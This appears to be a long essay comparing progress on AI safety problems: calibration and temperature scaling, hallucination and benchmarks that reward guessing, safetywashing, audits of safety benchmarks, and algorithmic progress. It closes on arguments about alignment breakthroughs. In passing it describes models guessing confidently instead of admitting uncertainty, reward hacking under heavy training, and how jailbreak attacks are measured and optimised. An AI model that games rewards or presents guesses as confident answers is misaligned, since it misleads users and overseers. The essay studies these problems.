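Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 75% in the first bin, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and 60% in the second, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

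A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. This model got 69 answers right out of 100, so if it gave 69% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also used the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The model scores 0.222 now and would score 0.214 if it always gave 69%. It would score 0.209 if it still gave each of the two groups its own confidence but lowered its 90% to 75%.

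ECE also depends on the number of bins. With many bins, each holds few answers, so chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that in one family of image classifiers, the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins.

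### One number against overconfidence

Forecasters worked on calibration long before machine learning did. In 1999 Platt gave classifiers a simple correction, which turns a raw score z for "yes" into a probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to examples kept out of training. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes, so there was little need to apply the formula to them.

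Twelve years later this was no longer true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The modern network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.5% against 4.9% for the old one. The paper linked the problem to larger networks and to newer training habits, such as penalising large weights less. Overconfidence was partly a side effect of progress in accuracy. Once a large network labels almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more certain. In one training run, this late phase cut the error on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

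The team's remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, T:

probability of class k = e^(z_k/T) ÷ Σ e^(z_j/T)

If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 87% with the usual T of 1 and 67% with T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. A program chooses T by finding the value that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of some held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

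The table compares the results with histogram binning, a method from 2001 that replaces each confidence score with the model's accuracy on held-out examples in the same bin.

| Data | Network | ECE before | After histogram binning | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 2.66% | 1.26% |
| Photographs of birds | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 4.34% | 1.85% |
| News articles | Averaging network | 8.02% | 3.60% | 4.11% |
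| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 4.36% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.58% | 0.83% |

More elaborate corrections often did worse. One with about ten thousand parameters raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-out set. A single parameter worked so well because these networks were overconfident in much the same way on nearly all inputs.

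### Was so cheap a remedy a breakthrough?

Temperature scaling is Platt's formula with b removed and one value of a shared by all the classes. Guo's team knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but physicists had used temperature in the same way for decades, and machine-learning researchers had used it since 2015 to train small networks to imitate large ones. On CIFAR-100, histogram binning, an older method, would have removed 91% as much error as temperature scaling did. Temperature scaling added more on ImageNet, where histogram binning would have removed only 31% as much.

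Although there was no earlier trend to measure the improvement against, the 2017 paper meets the definition of a breakthrough, mostly because it showed that accurate networks had a fault that few people were checking for. Its remedy involved very little invention, but it became the standard baseline, and researchers were still working out its mathematical properties in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

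### When the data changes

Temperature scaling assumes that future data will resemble the examples used to choose T. Ovadia's team tested this by corrupting ImageNet pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths. Temperature scaling lowered the networks' median ECE from 10.2% to 7.2%. But on ad-click data with some of the inputs scrambled, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

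An ensemble did much better on the corrupted pictures, with a median ECE of 3.2%. It averaged the probabilities from ten copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. Copies that agree on familiar pictures often disagree on strange ones, and the disagreement lowers the average confidence. Five copies gave most of the benefit but still took five times the computation of a single network. A single network with twice as many filters in each layer was no better calibrated on badly corrupted pictures, so extra size alone didn't explain the result. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE on the advertising data.

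The largest change came from people who were designing image classifiers mainly for accuracy rather than calibration. Minderer's team measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated without any correction. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as images became more corrupted. Both designs drop convolution, which slides small filters across an image and had dominated the field since AlexNet.

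Neither size nor the amount of training data fully explains the difference. After temperature scaling, one older network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture, though they did not identify which part matters. Within a family, larger networks were usually slightly worse calibrated on ordinary pictures but better on corrupted ones. The trend that had alarmed people in 2017 therefore applied to only one generation of networks.

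### Language models that know what they know

Early language models were poorly calibrated too. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers matched how often those answers were right, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported nearly the opposite in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. But the results depended heavily on the question format. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, and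 both accuracy and calibration got worse.

Most real questions don't come with lettered options, so the team tried two other methods. In the first, the model wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. Without examples, its estimates stayed near 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty worked examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

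In the second method, the model estimated its chance of success before answering. The team collected 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions and trained it to predict the share it would get right. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but the ability transferred only partly to other tasks. Given one question the model could answer and one it couldn't, the trivia-trained predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 93% of the time in arithmetic but only 61% of the time when the task was to complete a passage of a story. Training on examples from every task raised the story-completion figure to 85%.

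The predictor might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the team compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This suggests that the models had some information about their own knowledge.

This was a real advance over 2020, and most of it seems to have come from larger models and a better way of asking the questions. The team did not need a new calibration method for the multiple-choice result. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When the models gave an answer a probability of about 96%, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 93% of the time.

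### How preference training distorts confidence

GPT-4 was better calibrated before RLHF than after it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts, in which the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions rises about tenfold, from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after RLHF.

A simplified case shows why this happens. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of questions and B is right for the rest, and that the model can't tell which questions are which. Pretraining penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the average penalty is smallest when it gives A exactly 70%. Suppose reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest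 when q is 1. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits the shift, but the reward always pushes towards certainty. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that labellers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which adds to the problem.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of one model with 7 billion weights. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The study also grouped a model's answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer counted as one, and found that even pretrained models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. Size may therefore matter less than the 2022 results suggested, at least for short answers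 given without reasoning first.

The damage is often easy to repair. Kadavath's team found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF-trained model on three different tests, though they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead used further training, which cut the ECE of several preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%. Pushing that training too far to improve performance made calibration worse again. Newer corrections such as *DiCal* (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged, as temperature scaling does. Work on the problem has accumulated steadily since 2017, but models still need these corrections. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) is named for a bias that Kadavath's team suspected four years earlier.

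### Why tests reward guessing

Most users see a model's answers but never its probabilities. When a model lacks the information to answer, it responds either with "I don't know" or with something made up. Kalai's team, three of whose four members work at OpenAI, argues that developers encourage made-up answers by the way they test models.

Two models might each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. On the remaining 40, one responds "I don't know", and the other guesses and gets 10 right. If the test counts only correct answers, the model that guesses scores higher, 70 to 60. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

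"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is exactly 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so answering beats "I don't know" only when the model is more than 90% sure. Testers could vary the target and check whether the model's error rate changes to match, which would measure calibration without asking the model for a probability.

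Developers can also train models to state their confidence honestly by rewarding them for it. Kalai's team cites a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to reason about their uncertainty. The Brier score shows how such a reward can work. Suppose a model states its confidence q along with each answer and loses (q − 1)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is 70%, it loses 0.21 on average by stating 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Whatever the real chance is, the model loses least on average by stating it. The idea dates from 1950, but language models can now state a confidence and learn from the penalty.

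Some researchers think that no amount of training can remove hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai's team replies that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The team accepts that pretrained models will make errors. For instance, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to learn from. But a model can later learn to decline such questions, though it will then answer fewer of them. This view of the problem seems more useful because it treats hallucination as something we can avoid by choosing how often a model answers.

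### Guessing rates in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around that choice, *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Its main score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the guesser in the example above would score 40 and the other model 60. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13 out of a possible 100. It led mainly because it gave more right answers, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44.

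The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it fails to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences would mean little because the Claude and OpenAI models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but these differences are large.

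Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. The same edit lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but these rates can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's, which leave out every question that a model gets right.

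Artificial Analysis's rate measures abstention, not calibration. The lowest rate it listed in early autumn, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that evidently declines almost everything it doesn't know. The guesser in the example has a rate of 100%, but it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 25% confidence for each of its 40 guesses and full confidence for the rest. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, but its calibration couldn't be measured.

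Frequent guessing needn't lower a model's main score much either. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, one point behind the leader. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%, so it guessed on roughly seven in ten of the questions it couldn't answer. The test is designed to discourage guessing, but a wrong answer loses only one point, so a model still gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

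The differences between developers still show that a capable model doesn't have to guess often. Google had one of its models down to a rate of 4%, and Carbon, which topped Artificial Analysis's rankings that month, had a rate of 11%. Google also seems to have changed quickly. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13 and Artificial Analysis's later figure of 56% for its accuracy imply that it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. The published rates don't show whether Google found a new method or just trained its models to decline more readily, which would also have made them withhold some correct answers.

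In September 2025, OpenAI's researchers published the clearest account of why models guess, yet fourteen months later its newest model had the highest rate of the four. This suggests that the differences between the companies don't come from how much they know about the problem. Developers may reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, since a user who wants ideas may prefer a guess to a refusal. But as long as buyers compare models mainly by how many questions they answer correctly, a company that teaches its model to say "I don't know" will lose some of its lead.

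## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each of the seven problems, except possibly jailbreaks, had a new idea that changed how people worked on it. The table compares those ideas and marks each doubtful judgement with a question mark.

| Problem | New idea | Forerunners | First measured gain | Delay before use | Source of later gains | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
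| Image robustness | Training against the worst change an attack can find (2017) | Training on adversarial examples (2013) | 0% to 46% robust accuracy | About a year in research; products (?) | Mostly synthetic images | No new record since 2024 |
| Provable robustness | Tight guarantee from votes under noise (2019) | Looser guarantee (2018) | 16% to 49% certified accuracy | About a year in research; products (?) | Diffusion models built to make pictures | Little or no gain in accuracy since 2022 (?), but much cheaper |
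| Jailbreaks | Filters trained from written rules, plus monitoring that slows attackers (2025) (?) | Linear probes (2016), Constitutional AI (2022) | Ten minutes to seven hours of expert work (?) | Months | Spending and engineering (?) | Experts still succeed, often within hours |
| Sparse features | Theory of superposition (2022), then large sparse dictionaries (2023) | Sparse coding (1990s) | None on an agreed scale | About two years | Larger dictionaries, circuit tracing | Good for discovery; full understanding remote |
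| Activations in words | Training a describer and a reconstructor together (2026) | Similar proposal (2023), activation oracles (2025) | Under 3% to 12–15% success in one audit | None, or three years from the proposal (?) | Richer inputs, extra training | Mainly one company's audits (?); many false details |
| Reward modelling | Deep networks trained on human comparisons (2017) | Bradley–Terry formula (1952), small experiments (2012) | Nearly matched training on the true reward | Five years | Pretraining and better labelling, in unknown shares (?) | Strong on ordinary requests; reward hacking persists |
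| Calibration | Discovery of overconfidence, with a one-number remedy (2017) | Platt's formula (1999) | 16.5% to 1.3% error (?) | Almost none | New network designs, larger language models | Preference-trained models still need correcting |

The delays are the least reliable entries because they depend on which date counts as the start of the idea. Reward modelling took five years to reach ChatGPT if counted from the 2017 paper, and ten if counted from the first small experiments. Researchers took up adversarial training and randomised smoothing quickly, but leaderboards don't show how many products use them.

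Some of the first gains are doubtful too. The first gain against jailbreaks may have come mostly from spending on defences, and an older method would have removed nearly as much calibration error as temperature scaling did.

Every idea had forerunners. In four cases (adversarial training, sparse features, reward modelling and calibration), the central mathematics was at least eighteen years old. AI Impacts' formula can't convert any of the first gains into years of earlier progress, because it needs two earlier measurements and none of the problems had them. The seven cases therefore neither confirm nor rule out leaps as large as those AI Impacts found in other technologies.

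### Progress that came with better models

General progress in AI helped in all seven cases, though in different ways. Better image generators supplied training images for robust classifiers and the denoisers used in certified ones. Larger pretrained models made reward modelling practical and improved the calibration of language models. Capable language models labelled sparse features, wrote descriptions of activations and generated training data for jailbreak filters.

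These contributions are hard to add up. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a narrower question that they could answer with data: how well does a model's general ability predict its score on a safety benchmark? Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked as follows:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
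2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. That sum is a model's capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

In symbols, the capability score of model i is

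Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ, summed over the benchmarks j

where zᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability scores. The agreement between rankings is a Spearman correlation, which is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

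The table shows some of their results, with every measure arranged so that a higher score means a safer model. The two calibration rows use accuracy on the same questions instead of the capability score, and the pixel-attack row uses accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Measure | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities close to the outcomes | 95.5% |
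| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing in spite of them | −31.4% |
| PGD attacks on ImageNet | Resisting small pixel changes | −41.8% |
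| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. These included the tests of whether people like a model's answers, which is what reward modelling trains for. Jailbreak resistance and pixel robustness didn't improve with capability, and sycophancy got worse.

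The two calibration rows show how much can depend on a formula. The Brier score adds a penalty for miscalibration to a penalty for the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect calibration. In the earlier worked example, miscalibration accounted for only 0.0135 of the overconfident model's Brier score of 0.222. A model that gets nearly everything right has a small second penalty almost automatically, so ranking different models by Brier score is close to ranking them by accuracy. The score is still a fair way to compare two corrections to the same model.

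Fixed tests also become less useful over time. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, but scores on it came to have a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, so it had become another test of how good a classifier is. PGD attacks search for new weaknesses in each classifier, and their results didn't correlate with accuracy in this way.

A high correlation doesn't prove that safety work achieved nothing, because developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on training them to behave, which would produce the same correlation. A problem that larger models fix is also still fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to work on the problems that scale won't fix. I think most readers would agree that they go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons about risks from first principles,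 is a counterproductive guide to research.

The correlations show that people were bad at guessing which benchmarks tracked capability in 2024, and this has little bearing on arguments about far more capable systems.

General progress can help with safety even when the correlation between them is low. Among adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Yet nearly half of the total gain in the CIFAR-10 robustness record came in the years when better image generators arrived. The study tests whether a better model is automatically safer, but a safety team can also use better models as tools.

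Greater capability alone seems to have little effect on jailbreak resistance in either direction. *Safetywashing* reports weakly negative correlations, while in 2025 Davies, a tester at the AI Security Institute, found a slight upward trend, equivalent to a correlation of about 31%. This fits the view that developers' effort matters more than capability.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Three audits from 2026 raise doubts about the scores themselves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to test. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks within a group mostly did, but those for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all.

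Some safety benchmarks agreed more closely with tests of something else than with tests of the same concept. BBQ, a common test of bias, includes a question about Maria and John, who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly, and BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Using the same scoring method also predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did.

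Because the benchmarks agree only weakly, a jump on one is poor evidence of a jump on the concept it is named after. They may still be good benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues point out, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar trouble with tests of AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and scores it with F1, a measure that combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its alarms are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

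2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models tested. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller ones. AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it wasn't capable of completing the tasks. The same model came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

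Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with how well agents did ordinary tasks but no consistent relation to safety. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety also differed by developer. There were only a few models from each developer, but the pattern matches the large differences between companies in jailbreak resistance and in how often models guess.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), the widest of the three audits, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only risks that their designers had already defined, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms. Halving the failure rate on a pass-or-fail test needn't halve the harm, because the remaining failures could be the worst ones.

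### One change that looks like steady progress

The efficiency of training language models is a useful comparison because researchers measure it more consistently, by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same loss. Epoch AI researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving the computation about every eight months, which looks like a long run of improvements.

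To find the improvements, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced modern components with older ones to measure each one's contribution. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

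The team then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower, more demanding one. Extending the curves to the computation available in 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold, made up of three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling
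- about 2.6-fold from everything else

These factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. The move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total (ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360), and the first two changes together account for 88%.

Here is how one change can look like steady progress. Above a floor that no model can get below, the loss of each design falls as a power of the computation C. If the exponent is b for LSTMs and a larger b′ for Transformers, the Transformer's advantage is

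constant × C^k, where k = b′/b − 1

The advantage therefore grows whenever C does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that computation grows 4.1-fold a year and the Transformer's advantage grows about 63% a year, which corresponds to a k of about 0.35. If nobody invented anything after the Transformer, comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would still show 63% annual progress, while comparing it with an ordinary Transformer would show none.

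*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives a simpler version. Suppose the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. Under the usual method, this counts as a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year, although by assumption the algorithms stayed the same.

Something similar happened in provable robustness, where the score for denoising images before classifying them more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, mostly because better denoisers became available. The basic idea stayed the same throughout, although a chart of the scores looks like rapid invention. Adversarial training also kept improving for years as its training images improved. A smooth or rising line on a safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence that many separate ideas produced it.

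The 72% figure is much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI objects that the experiments used very little computation and that the conclusions extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the paper behind the figure may undervalue mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The paper estimates a constant twofold gain from them, while other studies estimate sevenfold or even twentyfold gains that grow with scale.

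Better data is a rival explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effect of model changes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the effect of switching from a 2019 collection of web pages to a carefully filtered 2025 one. They found that the data change contributed more, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's view that data and scale both played an important part seems safest. The basic point about baselines holds whatever the exact shares are.

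### Better measures and faster progress

A popular account of machine learning attributes progress to metrics. Once a goal can be scored easily and objectively, many people can compete on it, and small improvements become visible and add up. Occasionally a new paradigm replaces most of the old methods, as AlexNet did in computer vision and the pretrained model BERT did in language processing.

The problems with the best measures have not advanced fastest, which counts against the idea that metrics drive progress. Image robustness has had a trustworthy public leaderboard since 2020, but its progress slowed afterwards. Certified accuracy rests on proofs, yet at the usual perturbation distance it has barely improved since 2022. Reward modelling, by contrast, transformed language models while researchers still lacked a good test of how useful a reward model is in training.

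Good measures helped people tell real progress from false progress. Before AutoAttack, image defences could gain reputations they didn't deserve. But a score can just as easily attract effort to the wrong target. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both had precise, objective reconstruction scores. Improving those scores didn't reliably make the results more useful or more truthful.

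The evidence for the claim about paradigms is only a little stronger. Some safety methods disappeared, including most of the defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. But linear probes, a method from 2016, are now used to screen traffic for jailbreaks, temperature scaling is still a standard baseline, and reward models still use a formula from 1952. These methods survived changes in network design because they work with the outputs or activations of almost any network. Layer bounds depend much more on a network's internal design, and they fell behind, then partly recovered when researchers built networks to suit them. This pattern is only suggestive, because famous methods are the ones most likely to have survived.

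### Problems with an adversary

Whether a problem involves an adversary explains more of the difference between the cases. Accuracy on ordinary examples depends on how often a system fails, while security depends on whether anyone can find a failure. The best CIFAR-10 classifier labels 99.5% of ordinary images correctly, but the highest accuracy any classifier has reached under attack is 73.7%. Calibration involves no adversary, and temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error on data similar to the training data.

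The most convincing comparison is between two problems within reward modelling, because the people, data and methods are the same for both. By 2022 reward models predicted labellers' choices well, but they still become unreliable when a policy is trained hard against them. That training searches for the reward model's errors much as a deliberate attacker would.

This explanation also has exceptions. Nobody is trying to stop researchers from understanding ordinary networks, but complete understanding still seems remote. Jailbreak defences face determined attackers but improved quickly in 2025. Companies only had to make attacks slow and easy to detect, whereas image defences had to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and unlimited attempts.

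### Problems that nobody can state exactly

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that alignment would be harder than image robustness because researchers can't write down the goal. An image classifier should give an altered image its original label, but no one knows how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise.

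An automatic attack needs more than such a function, because it also has to measure whether it is getting closer to success. Researchers often use the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing to help as a substitute. If an attack fails to produce that opening, some other wording might still get the information. Text also consists of separate units, so attackers can't adjust a prompt by tiny amounts along a gradient, as they can with pixels. Carlini could judge an image defence in two days, but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

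Carlini allowed that a language model might be easier to defend than an image classifier, even though checking the defence is harder. An attacker can adjust about a million continuous values in an image, while a prompt might have a thousand words chosen from a fixed vocabulary.

The cases partly support this argument. The exactly stated problems led to the neatest breakthroughs. The min-max formula, the noise guarantee and temperature scaling can each be written on one line. Jailbreak testers, however, still disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak, and measure defences in hours of expert work. But reward modelling succeeded because it didn't need an exact statement of what people want. Comparisons were enough to make models much more helpful on ordinary requests, though not to keep the reward reliable under heavy training. An inexact goal seems to be a greater obstacle to proofs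 and dependable worst-case tests than to progress in general.

How far the comparison applies to alignment depends on whether alignment needs worst-case guarantees. Carlini thought about attackers because if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance either. But a model that attackers can break might still behave well in all ordinary use, so Carlini urged alignment researchers to avoid problems that include adversarial examples as a special case. Reward hacking suggests this may be difficult, because training can act as a search for loopholes even without an outside attacker.

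### How much seven cases can show

Wang and colleagues' results show how small samples can mislead. With seven models, two of their safety scores appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Patterns among the seven case histories could also be due to chance, and there are no more cases to check them against.

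The seven are also among the best-known problems in the field, so this selection favours ideas that worked. Thousands of papers on image defences had little lasting effect, and a random sample of safety research would contain many more like them. Areas without established benchmarks are also easy to miss. Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) because they lacked such benchmarks.

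The cases are also not independent. They all happened during the same deep-learning boom, so growth in data and computation could explain much of what they share. Diffusion models helped with both kinds of image robustness, linear probes from interpretability research were later used in jailbreak defence, and Anthropic's researchers worked on at least five of the seven problems. The three explanations overlap too, since a good measure is easier to build when the problem is stated exactly and harder to build when there is an adversary. Comparisons within a single case, such as the one between predicting labellers and withstanding training, avoid some of these difficulties and deserve more weight than any count across the seven cases.

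## Betting on breakthroughs in alignment

Seven cases are weak evidence, but people planning alignment work still have to decide how to spend their money and time. Some want to spend most of it looking for an idea nobody has had yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They argue that hard scientific problems are usually solved by a big insight, that incremental work won't change the outcome, and that trial and error stops working once a single failure can't be undone.

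### Why look for an idea nobody has had

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued for the first premise in 2022. In his view, someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners quickly see how much it would matter if it were true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test, and so do the central ideas of Darwin and Shannon. Ngo then reviewed the insights behind the main alignment proposals of the time, including that people can supervise a complex task better if they break it into parts, and that an AI will accept correction if it is uncertain about what people want. He judged none of them powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem.

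Ngo thinks many capable researchers miss this because they treat alignment like the rest of machine learning, where loosely directed tinkering often produces measurable gains. Ngo believes the training that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default, so tinkering tends to make a proposal's flaws harder to spot without removing them. But Ngo allowed that alignment might turn out to be mostly engineering, and that cautious use of existing methods might produce AI systems that could solve the rest.

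The test has exceptions, and Ngo gave some of them himself. Turing machines, for example, could easily have looked like a complicated mess before anyone had done something interesting with one. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that most great ideas went through stages that looked wrong, so anyone who applied the test early would have stopped the work that led to them. His objection seems right, and it makes the test a poor way to choose projects, though it is still a good way to examine a claim to have solved alignment.

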